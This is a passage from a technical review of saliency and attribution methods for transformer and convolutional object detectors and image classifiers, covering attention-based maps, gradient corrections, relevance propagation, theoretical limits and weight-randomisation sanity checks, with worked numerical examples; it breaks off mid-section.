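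Most evidence that this matters in practice comes from text classifiers. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set attention weights to zero in trained models, rescaled the remaining ones, and recorded when the predicted label changed. Removing the item with the largest weight usually left the label unchanged. They then removed items one after another until the label changed. In 10 of the 16 models that mixed information between words before the attention layer, for over half the texts, ranking items by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight changed the label after fewer removals than ranking them by the weights themselves. Ranking by the product of gradient and weight often did slightly better.

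In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention correlates with measures of importance based on gradients and on leaving words out. According to *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), they found that attention often did not correlate with the gradient measures, and that quite different attention weights could often produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that such findings do not rule out attention as an explanation in general, and proposed tests for when it can serve as one. Most of this debate concerns small models with a single attention mechanism, whereas DETR has many attention layers. The results are therefore a reason for suspicion, but they can't settle whether attention explains a detector's predictions.

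### Multiplying attention by the gradient

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, correct each attention matrix with the gradient of the target $y$, which for a detection is the class score of the chosen query:

$$\bar A=\mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A\circ A)^{+}\big], \qquad \nabla A=\frac{\partial y}{\partial A}$$

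The plus sign means that negative products become zero, and $\mathbb{E}_h$ is the average over heads. The gradient supplies what the weight leaves out. Within one head, a query receives $o=\sum_i a_iv_i$, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_i}=\frac{\partial y}{\partial o}\cdot v_i$$

The result is positive if the value vector at position $i$ points in a direction that raises the score, and negative if it points the other way.

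In an example with two heads and three image cells, the first head has weights (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and gradients (−1, 2, 0), and the second has weights (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) and gradients (1, 1, 0). Multiplying each weight by its gradient gives (−0.6, 0.6, 0) for the first head and (0.2, 0.2, 0) for the second. Setting the negative value to zero and averaging the two heads gives (0.1, 0.4, 0), which ranks cell 2 first. Averaging the raw weights instead gives (0.4, 0.25, 0.35), which ranks cell 1 first and cell 2 last.

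The formula resembles ODAM's, with attention weights in place of activations, but it drops negative values before summing. Cell 1 therefore gets a positive value even though it lowers the score through the first head by more than it raises it through the second. The weights in a row must also add up to 1, so one can grow only if others shrink, but the gradient is computed as if they were independent. If all three gradients in a head were 2, moving attention from one cell to another would not change the score to a first approximation, yet the corrected map would look exactly like the raw one.

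### Relevance updates through the layers

A corrected matrix covers one layer, but a detection depends on all of them. Moreover, the encoder's self-attention has mixed the image positions before the decoder uses them, so the vector at one position contains information from others. Chefer and colleagues keep track of this with three tables of relevance. $R^{ee}$ relates encoder positions to each other, $R^{dd}$ relates object queries to each other, and $R^{de}$ relates queries to positions. The first two start as identity matrices, because each vector initially contains only itself, and $R^{de}$ starts at zero. The method then goes through the layers in the order in which the detector runs them:

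| Layer | Update |
|---|---|
| Encoder self-attention | $R^{ee}\leftarrow R^{ee}+\bar A R^{ee}$ |
| Decoder self-attention | $R^{dd}\leftarrow R^{dd}+\bar A R^{dd}$ and $R^{de}\leftarrow R^{de}+\bar A R^{de}$ |
| Decoder cross-attention | $R^{de}\leftarrow R^{de}+(\bar R^{dd})^{T}\bar A\bar R^{ee}$ |

Each update adds to the old table because a transformer layer adds its output to its input. The bar over $R^{dd}$ and $R^{ee}$ means that the matrix is normalised by subtracting the identity matrix, dividing each row by its sum, and adding the identity back. At the end, row $j$ of $R^{de}$ is the map for detection $j$.

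Suppose that an image has two cells, the first over a pair of skis and the second over the ski poles, and that the corrected attention of a single encoder layer is

$$\bar A=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.3\\0&0.2\end{pmatrix}, \quad\text{so that}\quad R^{ee}=\begin{pmatrix}1.1&0.3\\0&1.2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \bar R^{ee}=\begin{pmatrix}1.25&0.75\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The 0.3 means that the vector over the skis has absorbed information from the poles. Now let the query for the skis have the corrected cross-attention row (0.4, 0), and leave out any exchange between queries, so that $\bar R^{dd}$ is the identity. The update gives

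$$\begin{pmatrix}0.4&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1.25&0.75\\0&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.3\end{pmatrix}$$

The map assigns the poles three eighths of the total, even though the query has no direct cross-attention to them, so a map of the cross-attention alone would leave them out. In the next decoder layer, the query for the skis may also attend to the query for the skier. If the corrected weight is 0.2 and the skier's row is (0, 0.5), this adds (0, 0.1) to the map for the skis.

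The poles' brightness depends heavily on the normalisation. Without it, the result would be (0.44, 0.12), and the poles' share would fall to about a fifth. If every number in the encoder's matrix were a hundred times smaller, the poles' share would be 0.3% without the normalisation and still three eighths with it. Chefer and colleagues normalise because multiplying by gradients makes the numbers small, and they want a position's own content and what it absorbed from elsewhere to count equally. This equal weighting is a convention, and the detector may weigh the two quite differently.

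To compare methods on DETR, each map was turned into a mask of the detected object and scored against human-drawn outlines in 5,000 COCO images, which is a weak test of faithfulness. Small objects were left out, and an overlap as low as 0.2 counted as a match. Average precision was 13.1 with the relevance updates, 7.2 with the best competing method and 5.6 with the last layer's raw attention. A variant that left the self-attention tables out of the cross-attention update still scored 11.5, so most of the lead over raw attention remains without tracking the encoder. Because the raw map used only one layer, the comparison can't separate the effect of the gradients from that of the extra layers.

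### The case for attention from every layer

Beemelmanns, Zahr and Eckstein (2023), in *Explainable Multi-Camera 3D Object Detection with Transformer-Based Saliency Maps*, separated the two factors. They studied SpatialDETR, which predicts 3D boxes from the images of six cameras on a car. It has a decoder like DETR's but no encoder, because self-attention among the features of six images would require a lot of computation.

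Looking through its attention maps, they noticed that each of the six decoder layers concentrated on a different part of an object. For pedestrians, the layers favoured the lower torso and the legs. They concluded that a map from the last layer alone is incomplete, and proposed two ways of using all the layers:

$$S_{\text{mean}}=\mathbb{E}_l\big[\mathbb{E}_h[A_l]\big], \qquad S_{\text{max}}=\max_l\,\max_h A_l$$

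Here $A_l$ is the cross-attention of layer $l$. The first rule averages over heads and layers, and the second keeps the largest weight at each position across all heads and layers. They compared these maps with last-layer attention and two gradient methods. One, which they call Grad-CAM, averages $(\nabla A_l\circ A_l)^{+}$ over all heads and layers. The other adapts the relevance updates of Chefer and colleagues. Without an encoder there is no $R^{ee}$, so the cross-attention update shortens to $R^{de}\leftarrow R^{de}+(\bar R^{dd})^{T}\bar A$.

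Beemelmanns and colleagues argue that raw attention is simpler, explains better, and needs far less memory and time because it requires no backward pass. They claim in their abstract that the proposed method outperforms the others, but when they hid pixels, the maximum over layers and the all-layer gradient method did best, about equally well. The mean followed, and last-layer attention and the adapted relevance updates did worse. These results support using every layer, but they support dropping the gradient only to save memory and time. The authors suggest that the relevance updates did poorly because their design does not suit a detector without an encoder.

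Another limit is that their pseudocode adds together the maps of all queries whose score passes the detection threshold, so the pixel test ranked image-wide maps. A gradient correction could help separate one object's evidence from its neighbour's and still make little difference to this sum. They also judged that the maps passed a check with random weights, but they ran this check only on the maximum rule.

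### EIVE: following one query without gradients

Xiang, Li and Dai (2026) go further in *EIVE* and present cross-attention as the path by which image features reach a detection. They argue that attention is part of the detector's prediction, while gradient and masking methods rely on external procedures that are less consistent with how the detector reaches that prediction. EIVE needs only the values the detector computes in a normal run. With DETR on COCO, it took 0.04 seconds per object, compared with 0.17 for ODAM.

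The method first has to find the right query. The user specifies a target class $c$ and a target box $b$. For query $i$ in decoder layer $l$, EIVE multiplies the predicted probability of that class by the overlap between the predicted box and the target box:

$$\phi(i,l)=p_{l,i}(c)\cdot\mathrm{IoU}(b_{l,i},b)$$

EIVE selects the query with the highest value in the last decoder layer and uses the same query in all six. This works because DETR's training attaches a prediction network to every decoder layer, so each query has a class and a box at every layer. In detectors such as Deformable DETR, a query takes information from only a few sampling points on feature maps of several resolutions. EIVE places the attention weights at those points, enlarges the resulting grids to image size, and averages them.

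The same formula then gives each layer a weight. If the selected query predicts "dog" with a probability of 0.5 and an overlap of 0.4 in an early layer, and with 0.9 and 0.9 in the last, the values are 0.2 and 0.81. With only these two layers, their weights would be about 0.2 and 0.8. EIVE rescales each layer's map $M_l$ so that it adds up to 1, and combines the maps in two ways, using the normalised layer weights $w_l$ and a small constant $\epsilon$ that prevents the logarithm of zero:

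$$S_{\text{arith}}=\sum_l w_lM_l, \qquad S_{\text{geom}}=\exp\Big(\sum_l w_l\log(M_l+\epsilon)\Big), \qquad S=\sqrt{S_{\text{arith}}\circ S_{\text{geom}}+\epsilon}$$

The arithmetic mean keeps a region that was bright in any layer, while the geometric mean favours regions that were bright in all of them. With two equally weighted layers, a cell with values of 0.4 and 0.001 gets 0.2 from the arithmetic mean, 0.02 from the geometric mean, and about 0.06 in the combined map. A cell with 0.2 in both layers gets 0.2 in all three. A final step rescales the map to the range 0 to 1.

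The geometric mean fits poorly with what Beemelmanns and colleagues observed. If one layer uses the torso to classify a pedestrian and another uses the feet to locate the bottom of the box, both regions matter, but EIVE dims both because the layers disagree. Beemelmanns and colleagues' maximum rule would keep both. The geometric mean makes a map more compact, which Xiang and colleagues regard as an improvement, but a detector that relies on scattered evidence should have a scattered map. For DETR on COCO, including the five earlier layers raised the share of the map's brightness inside the object's box only from 75% to 77%.

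Xiang and colleagues also use the maps in training, penalizing attention far from the labelled box. In one of their settings, Deformable DETR's average precision on COCO rose from 38.2% to 39.6%. As with Odam-Train, this training produces a different detector, and its well-placed maps are weaker evidence of what mattered to a detection because the training rewarded that placement.

### What each side has to assume

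The rules can give completely different results for the same numbers. The table reuses the three-cell example, but the two heads are now two decoder layers with one head each. For EIVE, the layers have equal weight, and the values shown are from before the final stretching.

| Rule | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, last layer | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Attention, mean over layers | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
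| Attention, maximum over layers | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| EIVE | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Attention times gradient, mean over layers | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |

Only the gradient shows that cell 3, which receives a lot of attention, has no effect on the score. Cell 2 is the brightest in the gradient map, but EIVE's stretching would set it to zero. If the gradients were equal everywhere, the last row would be proportional to the mean attention. Attention-only methods therefore assume that all the value vectors a query collects change the target in roughly the same direction and by similar amounts. The near tie that Beemelmanns and colleagues found is what one would expect if this assumption held approximately for SpatialDETR, but their image-wide maps are a weak test of it.

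EIVE also assumes that a query represents the same object in every layer. Carion and colleagues found that DETR's first decoder layer often gives several predictions for one object and that later layers suppress the duplicates, so a query's role can change between layers. The layer weights reduce this problem somewhat, because a layer in which the query's box was elsewhere gets little weight.

Gradient methods need other assumptions. They use the effect of a tiny change in a weight to estimate what the whole weight contributed, although later layers are not linear. Chefer and colleagues further assume that products of corrected attention matrices describe how information travels between layers, although their updates leave out each layer's feed-forward network. In DETR, the vector at a position may hold information from elsewhere in the picture. Tracking the encoder at least addresses this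 problem, which EIVE does not address.

Xiang and colleagues' experiments do not settle the disagreement, because they computed their gradient baselines at the last stage of the backbone, before the transformer, and did not include gradient-weighted attention. This is easy to overlook because the name "Grad-CAM" is used for different calculations. Chefer and colleagues apply it to the heads of the last attention layer, Beemelmanns and colleagues to the cross-attention of all layers, and Xiang and colleagues to convolutional feature maps. Wall and colleagues examined 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a similar method to vision transformers and found that most do not fully describe how they adapted it.

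The choice matters most when someone uses a map to diagnose an error. In one of Xiang and colleagues' examples, DETR drew a good box around a person but labelled it "bed", and the query's last-layer attention was spread over a quilt, a pillow and a wooden board. They conclude that these surroundings misled the detector. That is plausible, but the attention map would be the same if the quilt had lowered the "bed" score and the person's outline had raised it. The gradient of the "bed" score with respect to the attention weights would help distinguish the two explanations.

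## What mathematics shows about gradient maps before any experiment

Some properties of a gradient map follow from its formula and the detector's architecture, so one can work them out before training or testing anything. These properties limit what a map's brightness can mean, and in some cases they explain why a map highlights the right object.

### When the products add up to the target

ODAM's products of activation and gradient add up to the target $y$ if $y$ is a weighted sum of activations. The same holds for a network of convolutions, ReLUs and max-pooling (which keeps the largest value in each small window), as long as no layer adds a constant, or bias. Doubling all the activations in such a network doubles the output, and Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions gives the rest:

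$$y(tA)=t\,y(A)\ \text{ for all } t>0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \sum_{k,i,j}A^k_{ij}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}=y(A)$$

Real detectors have biases, and ODAM also blurs the gradient and removes negative totals. The table shows how such changes affect the four-cell example, where the activations are (2, 0, 2, 0) and the target is 3 times cell 1.

| Change | Map | Sum of map | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
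| None | (6, 0, 0, 0) | 6 | 6 |
| Score has a bias of 1 | (6, 0, 0, 0) | 6 | 7 |
| Gradient smoothed with weights (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) | (3, 0, 0, 0) | 3 | 6 |
| Cell 3 lowers the score, negative values kept | (6, 0, −2, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| Cell 3 lowers the score, negative values removed | (6, 0, 0, 0) | 6 | 4 |
| Sigmoid applied to the score | (0.015, 0, 0, 0) | 0.015 | 0.998 |
| Activations normalised over the grid | (3, 0, −3, 0) | 0 | 3 |

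A bias has no position in the picture, so a map has no natural place to put it. Smoothing turns the gradient (3, 0, 0, 0) into (1.5, 0.75, 0, 0). Half of the original gradient now falls on the empty cell 2 or beyond the edge of the grid, and the map's sum drops to 3. Smoothing can also increase the sum. If cell 2 had an activation of 8, the smoothed map would be (3, 6, 0, 0), and its brightest cell would have no effect on the score.

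In the last row, the network subtracts the mean of the four activations and divides by their standard deviation before it computes the score. Doubling the activations then leaves the score unchanged, so the products must add up to zero whatever the score is. Some detection heads contain normalisation layers like this, and in those heads ODAM's final ReLU would keep the positive terms of a zero sum and discard the negative ones.

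For these reasons, the total brightness of an ODAM map does not measure how much evidence the detector had. Even if the map's values summed exactly to the score, that would guarantee little, since a rule that always put the whole score in cell 4 would also achieve this.

A correct product is also easy to misread. Suppose one feature responds to both an object and glare, with an activation of 2 + 1 = 3, and another responds only to the glare, with an activation of 1. A detector can subtract the second from the first to get a score of 2, which depends only on the object. The products, 3 and −1, describe this calculation correctly, but the −1 is not evidence that the object is absent, because the second feature carries no information about the object and only cancels the glare in the first.

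### Saturation and vanishing gradients

A gradient can be zero at a feature that the score depends on. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, lists this as gradient saturation, where the gradient is uninformative at the point in question and the map misses important features. Consider a detector that recognises a person by the head or the feet, and to a small extent by a bag:

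$$y=4\min(a_{\text{head}}+a_{\text{feet}},\,1)+0.5\,a_{\text{bag}}$$

If all three activations are 1, the score is 4.5 and the gradient is (0, 0, 0.5), so the map shows only the bag. Removing the head alone would not change the score, so a test that removes one feature at a time would match the map. But removing the head and the feet together would lower the score by 4 points.

A ReLU network can compute this function because $\min(u,1)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-u)$, which needs a bias. Near this point the function is $4+0.5\,a_{\text{bag}}$, so the missing 4 points are a local constant, and the map omits them as it omits a bias. In a ReLU network without biases, the sum property means that the gradient cannot be zero everywhere when the score is nonzero.

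Saturation inside a network changes the shape of a map because it removes some evidence from the map and leaves the rest, whereas saturation in a final sigmoid only scales the whole map down. Vanishing gradients can also be harmless. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by one matrix per layer, so if each of ten layers halved it, about a thousandth would remain, but rescaling the map would undo this uniform loss.

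Attention can saturate as well. The derivative of a softmax weight $a$ with respect to its own raw score is $a(1-a)$, which is only about 0.01 when $a$ is 0.99. Chefer and colleagues differentiate with respect to the weight itself, so the softmax in that weight's own layer does not contribute this factor. Later attention layers still can, because the gradient passes back through them from the output.

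Integrated gradients, one of the methods in *DExT*, avoids this kind of saturation because its path also passes through inputs where the gradient is not zero. On a straight path from a baseline of (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), the head and the feet each have a gradient of 4 for the first half and 0 for the second. The result is (2, 2, 0.5), which adds up to 4.5. However, the map depends on the baseline, so a black image and a blurred one can give different maps.

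### A map can find the object without any learned weights

ODAM singles out an object because the gradient of a detection's score is large near that detection. In many convolutional detectors, the architecture alone guarantees part of this pattern. The argument below is deduced from how detection heads work and is not a published result.

Let $N$ be the set of cells in a feature map that a given output can depend on. In a convolutional head, the sizes of the filters and the number of layers determine $N$, and the values of the weights play no part. For any weights at all,

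$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}=0 \quad\text{for every cell } (i,j)\notin N$$

An unsmoothed ODAM map is therefore zero outside $N$, and smoothing can only spread it by the width of the filter. In the four-cell example, replacing the learned weight 3 by a random 0.5 changes the map from (6, 0, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0, 0). After the usual rescaling, both maps are (1, 0, 0, 0). The second contains nothing that the head learned, yet it picks out the first object and ignores the second. (A negative random weight would leave this map empty, but with hundreds of channels some cells in $N$ will usually have a positive total.)

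$N$ covers the right object because the trained detector has already located it. When the user picks a detection whose box surrounds a person, the output behind that box sits at a grid position on or near the person. A map centred on that position therefore covers the person even if the rest of the calculation is meaningless.

Random heads also tend to produce larger gradients in the middle of $N$. In RetinaNet's head, $N$ is a block of 11 by 11 cells, and far more paths lead from the output to the central cells than to the corners. If the weights are independent and random with zero mean, and the ReLUs are left out, the average squared gradient at a cell is proportional to the number of paths that reach it. The central 5 by 5 cells are 21% of the block's area but receive 68% of the paths. An untrained head therefore produces a soft-edged spot in the middle of the block, where most detected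 objects are.

Region cropping, as in Faster R-CNN, has the same effect as a small head. G-CAME's Gaussian mask would centre the map on the chosen cell in any architecture. The argument does not apply to Grad-CAM on a whole feature map, but only because Grad-CAM discards the gradient's location.

The guarantee weakens when distant cells can influence the output. In DETR, an object query can receive information from the entire picture, so only training can make its map local. Normalisation over space also connects distant cells. In the last row of the table above, cell 3 has a gradient of −1.5 although the score uses only the normalised value of cell 1. On a grid of 80 by 80 cells, any one distant cell would typically have far less influence, so the map may look local even though this is no longer strictly guaranteed. Taking the gradient back to the pixels weakens the guarantee further, because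 each cell of a feature map depends on a large area of the image.

This matters for localisation scores, such as the share of a map's brightness inside the object's box. A random-weight model can provide a floor for these scores. The tester records the position, anchor and class of the output behind a detection, replaces the weights with random ones, and computes the map for the same output. For a two-stage detector, the proposed rectangle must also stay fixed. The floor is the average score over many random draws of the weights. If a method scored 75% on the trained detector and averaged 60% on random ones, only the remaining 15 points could come from what the detector learned.

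It is useful to compute two floors, one with only the head randomised and one with the whole network randomised. The first keeps the trained backbone's activations in the product, and these may already outline objects. The second removes that contribution, so the difference between the two floors indicates how much of the score comes from the backbone's trained features. A method that fails to beat the floor may still be faithful, since the detector may really have used the region that the architecture favours, but its localisation score provides no evidence of faithfulness. A faithful map can even score below the floor if the detector relied on something outside the box.

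### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

By the locality argument, an untrained detector's gradient map is in the right place but needn't look like anything. Guided backpropagation maps, however, can look like the object even when the network is untrained. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) prove this in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* for a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and one fully connected layer, with all weights drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $c$.

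The network cuts the image $x$ into overlapping patches $y_j$ and compares each with filters $w_i$. A weight $V_{ij}$ connects filter $i$ at patch $j$ to the score. Both kinds of map then have the form

$$s(x)\propto\sum_j D_j^{T}\sum_i h(V_{ij})\,w_i\,\mathbb{1}\big[w_i^{T}y_j>0\big]$$

where $D_j^T$ puts a patch back in its place in the image, and the last factor is 1 if the filter responded to the patch and 0 otherwise. For the plain gradient, $h(V)=V$. Guided backpropagation uses $h(V)=\max(V,0)$, because it sets negative gradients to zero on the way back.

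With enough filters, the inner sum is close to the number of filters times its expected value. The filters that responded to a patch all point partly in its direction, and their other components cancel on average, so their mean is a small copy of the patch. For guided backpropagation, the expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(V,0)]\cdot\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\mathbb{1}[w^{T}y_j>0]\big]=\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\cdot\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y_j}{\|y_j\|}$$

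If the patches all have about the same norm, their sum is approximately the original image, ignoring the borders. The class makes no difference because the positive part of $V$ has the same mean for every class. For the plain gradient, the first factor is $\mathbb{E}[V]=0$, so the copies of the patch cancel and the map is approximately random noise.

The result depends on small filters. Nie and colleagues estimate that when each filter covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, at most on the order of a thousand filters are enough for an error below 0.1. A fully connected network would need an unrealistic number, because each filter covers the entire image. Max-pooling and additional random layers barely change the conclusion.

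The argument is less rigorous for trained networks. Trained filters respond to only some patches, such as those with edges, so guided backpropagation recovers only part of the image. This part is nearly the same for every class. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the weights leading into two neurons of the first fully connected layer, which have very similar distributions in the classifier VGG-16. Their explanation works if the weights behave like independent draws from those distributions, but training does not guarantee that.

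Among the object-specific methods, the analysis applies to guided backpropagation as used in *DExT*, with or without noise averaging. It does not apply to ODAM or ODSmoothGrad, which use ordinary gradients and don't remove negative values at every layer. The theorem also covers a network with a fully connected output, where each output can depend on the whole image. In a detector with a convolutional head, guided backpropagation would probably recover only the part of the image that a detection can depend on. The map would then be a sharp picture of the right object, even with random weights, and it could be almost the same for "dog" as for "cat".

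### How modified rules lose the target

Guided backpropagation is one of several methods that replace the gradient with a different rule for passing a score back through the network. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) show in *When Explanations Lie* that, under many of these rules, the signal gradually loses information about which output it started from.

Their main example is the $z^+$ rule, which several methods share, including versions of layer-wise relevance propagation and deep Taylor decomposition. Each unit passes its relevance back to its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions. A unit with contributions of 3, 1 and −2 gives three quarters to the first input, one quarter to the second and nothing to the third. Each layer thus multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries, and the map comes from a product of such matrices, applied to a vector $v$ that encodes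 the target:

$$r=Z_1^+Z_2^+\cdots Z_n^+\,v$$

For example, suppose every layer has the matrix with rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), and the vectors for the classes "cat" and "dog" start as (1, 0) and (0, 1). After one layer, the vectors are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). After five layers, they are (0.5002, 0.4998) and (0.4998, 0.5002), so the two maps look the same.

The general proof uses the cone that contains the columns of a non-negative matrix. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix produces new columns inside that cone. The theorem requires the sequence of matrices to have a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. Under these conditions, the cone keeps shrinking until all columns point in one direction $c$ and the product has the form $c\gamma^{T}$. Then $r=c\,(\gamma^{T}v)$, where $\gamma^{T}v$ is a single number. The target can therefore change the map's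 brightness, which rescaling removes, but not its pattern.

Real networks have a finite number of layers, so Sixt and colleagues also measured how fast the directions converge. They passed pairs of random vectors back through trained classifiers and computed the cosine between the results. For most of the modified rules the cosine reached at least 0.99, and for the $z^+$ rule it exceeded 0.999999 even in a six-layer network. The directions did not converge for DeepLIFT, which compares the input with a reference input and lets positive and negative relevance mix. They also did not converge for the simplest rule of layer-wise relevance propagation, which equals gradient times input in ReLU networks once biases count as weights. A matrix with negative entries can keep directions apart, as a rotation does, but is not guaranteed to.

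Convolutions complicate this result. With 1 by 1 filters, relevance never moves between positions, so convergence happens separately at each one. The target can still determine how much relevance each position gets, but the pattern across channels there becomes independent of the target. Sixt and colleagues saw something similar in VGG-16 with a mixed rule, where the last layers could rescale coarse regions of the map but not change which details appeared inside them. In a detector, such a map could be bright on the right person even if the details in that region were unrelated to the "person" score.

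The theorem does not cover ODAM, Grad-CAM, ODSmoothGrad or integrated gradients, since they all use ordinary gradients. Chefer and colleagues' relevance updates for transformers are a less obvious case because they multiply non-negative matrices. But each of those matrices contains the gradient of the chosen score, whereas under the $z^+$ rule the target enters only through $v$. Even if the product converged to a single direction, that direction could differ between detections. According to Sixt and colleagues, subtracting another class's map does not repair a rule that has converged. This objection does not apply to Xia and colleagues' difference maps, because they subtract ODAM maps.

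*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets the modified rules differently. It argues that the maps represent the input information that the network used in its decision rather than scoring the inputs, and notes that such maps have helped to find spurious correlations. The two interpretations can both be true. A map of the information that passes through a network could reveal a watermark that the network responds to, but if the map is the same for every class, it can't show which class the watermark favoured.

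### What the impossibility theorems rule out

The last result, from *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024), concerns methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at a baseline, or its average output over several baselines. It is linear if the map for a sum of single-feature functions is the sum of their separate maps. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

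The proof constructs models that behave differently near the input but have the same map. For example, suppose a model has one feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Let $f(t)=t$, and let $g$ rise linearly from 0 to 1.1 at $t=0.9$ and then fall with a slope of −1, so that $g(1)=1$. Completeness requires the feature's attribution to be 1 for both functions, but increasing the feature slightly from 1 raises $f$ and lowers $g$.

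Anyone who has only the value 1 must give the same answer for both functions. If they answer "it rises" with probability $p$, they are right about $f$ with probability $p$ and about $g$ with probability $1-p$. These probabilities add up to 1, so the answers are on average no better than guessing. Linearity extends the construction to models with many features. The class of possible models must be rich enough to contain functions like $g$, a condition neural networks easily meet, and the baseline must be far enough from the input for the function to bend between them.

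Bilodeau and colleagues show that complete and linear methods can fail to beat guessing in the worst case, but do not show that this happens on a typical trained detector. Among the object-specific methods covered so far, the theorems apply to integrated gradients in *DExT*. They do not apply to the plain gradient, which correctly gives 1 for $f$ and −1 for $g$. They also do not apply to ODAM, because its smoothing and removal of negative values break completeness.

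A method that the theorems don't cover can still be unfaithful. For example, if the feature in the same two functions drops from 1 to 0, as it might when someone erases part of the picture, both outputs fall by 1. Integrated gradients predicts this correctly for both functions, but gradient times input gives −1 for $g$, which has the wrong sign. A map can therefore be right about small changes and wrong about removal, or the reverse. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the exact question first, and they point out that evaluating the model repeatedly on altered inputs can then answer it better than a more complicated attribution method.

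## Randomising weights and labels in image classifiers

The theorem about guided backpropagation covers a small network with random weights. In a realistic network, one can test how much a map depends on training by destroying what the network has learned and checking whether the map changes. Adebayo and colleagues did this for image classifiers by overwriting the weights and by shuffling the training labels. Later researchers disagree about how to run such tests and what a pass or a failure means.

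### Overwriting the weights

In the weight randomisation test, the tester computes a map for one image and one class, replaces some of the network's weights with random numbers, and computes the map again. Adebayo and colleagues used two schedules. In cascading randomisation, they replaced the weights of the output layer, then also those of the layer before it, and so on until no learned weights remained. In independent randomisation, they replaced the weights of one layer at a time and left the rest as trained. This indicates which layers the map depends on.

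Let $e$ be the original map and $\hat e_l$ the map after every layer from the output layer $L$ down to layer $l$ has random weights. Cascading randomisation then gives a series of similarity scores:

$$\rho(e,\hat e_L),\ \rho(e,\hat e_{L-1}),\ \dots,\ \rho(e,\hat e_1)$$

The largest network in their main experiments was Inception v3, trained to classify everyday photographs from the ImageNet dataset. They randomised it in 17 steps, replacing biases and normalisation-layer variables as well as weights at each step. They also trained a small convolutional network and a fully connected network on MNIST (small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits) and on Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothes in the same format). On MNIST, the convolutional network classified 99.2% of the test pictures correctly and the fully connected network 98.7%.

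### Shuffling the labels

Unlike a network with random weights, the network in the label randomisation test has been trained, but on labels unrelated to what the pictures show. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels of MNIST and Fashion MNIST and trained new networks until they reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels. A network can only do this by memorising individual pictures, so it does no better than guessing on new ones. They then compared the saliency maps this network produced for test pictures with those from a network trained on the true labels.

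They imagine CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the map for a scan stayed the same after training on such data, it could not explain anything about how the scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

### How similar are two maps?

Adebayo and colleagues relied mainly on two scores. Spearman's rank correlation replaces each pixel's value by its rank and measures how well the two rankings agree. For $n$ pixels without ties, it is

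$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between pixel $i$'s ranks in the two maps. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones about 0, and reversed ones −1. Adebayo and colleagues computed it once with signed values and once with absolute values.

The structural similarity index (SSIM), which comes from research on image quality, compares two maps patch by patch. If $a$ and $b$ stand for the values of the two maps in one patch, the score is

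$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{2\,\bar a\,\bar b+C_1}{\bar a^2+\bar b^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(a,b)+C_2}{\mathrm{var}(a)+\mathrm{var}(b)+C_2}$$

A bar marks the mean over the patch, and var and cov are the variance and covariance. The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero. The first factor is close to 1 if the patches are about equally bright, and the second is close to 1 if their values rise and fall together.

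To calibrate the scores, Adebayo and colleagues compared the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet pictures with random noise. All average scores were within 0.002 of zero, so a clearly higher score indicates that two maps share some structure.

### Which maps changed

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed the weight test in every network and on every dataset, because its maps barely changed however many layers had random weights. For a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays, the maps before and after complete randomisation were virtually indistinguishable. With shuffled labels, guided backpropagation's maps changed but still gave most of the digit a positive value, so a viewer could easily have mistaken them for sensible explanations.

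Guided Grad-CAM failed too. It sharpens Grad-CAM's blurry regions by multiplying an enlarged Grad-CAM map, pixel by pixel, by a guided backpropagation map. All the fine detail comes from guided backpropagation, which barely depends on training. If new weights lower the Grad-CAM value of a region from 0.8 to 0.4, every line in that region fades by half, but the pattern of lines stays the same.

The contrast between Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM is less clear in the scores. On Inception v3, Grad-CAM's SSIM was about as high as those of Guided Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, and higher than those of the other methods. The formula suggests that this is because Grad-CAM enlarges a very small grid, so its values hardly vary within the 5 by 5 pixel windows that Adebayo and colleagues used. When the variances of both maps within a window are tiny compared with $C_2$, the second factor is close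 to 1 whatever the maps look like. A high SSIM between two smooth maps is therefore poor evidence that a method ignores the weights.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. Their maps still showed the recognisable shape of a bird after several blocks were randomised, and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high. But the rank correlation of signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

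### Why the outline survives

Both methods multiply a gradient by the image, or by its difference from a baseline image, so the image itself forms part of the map. Take an image of five pixels with brightness 1 to 5, and suppose that the gradient has size 1 everywhere and only its signs change when the weights do:

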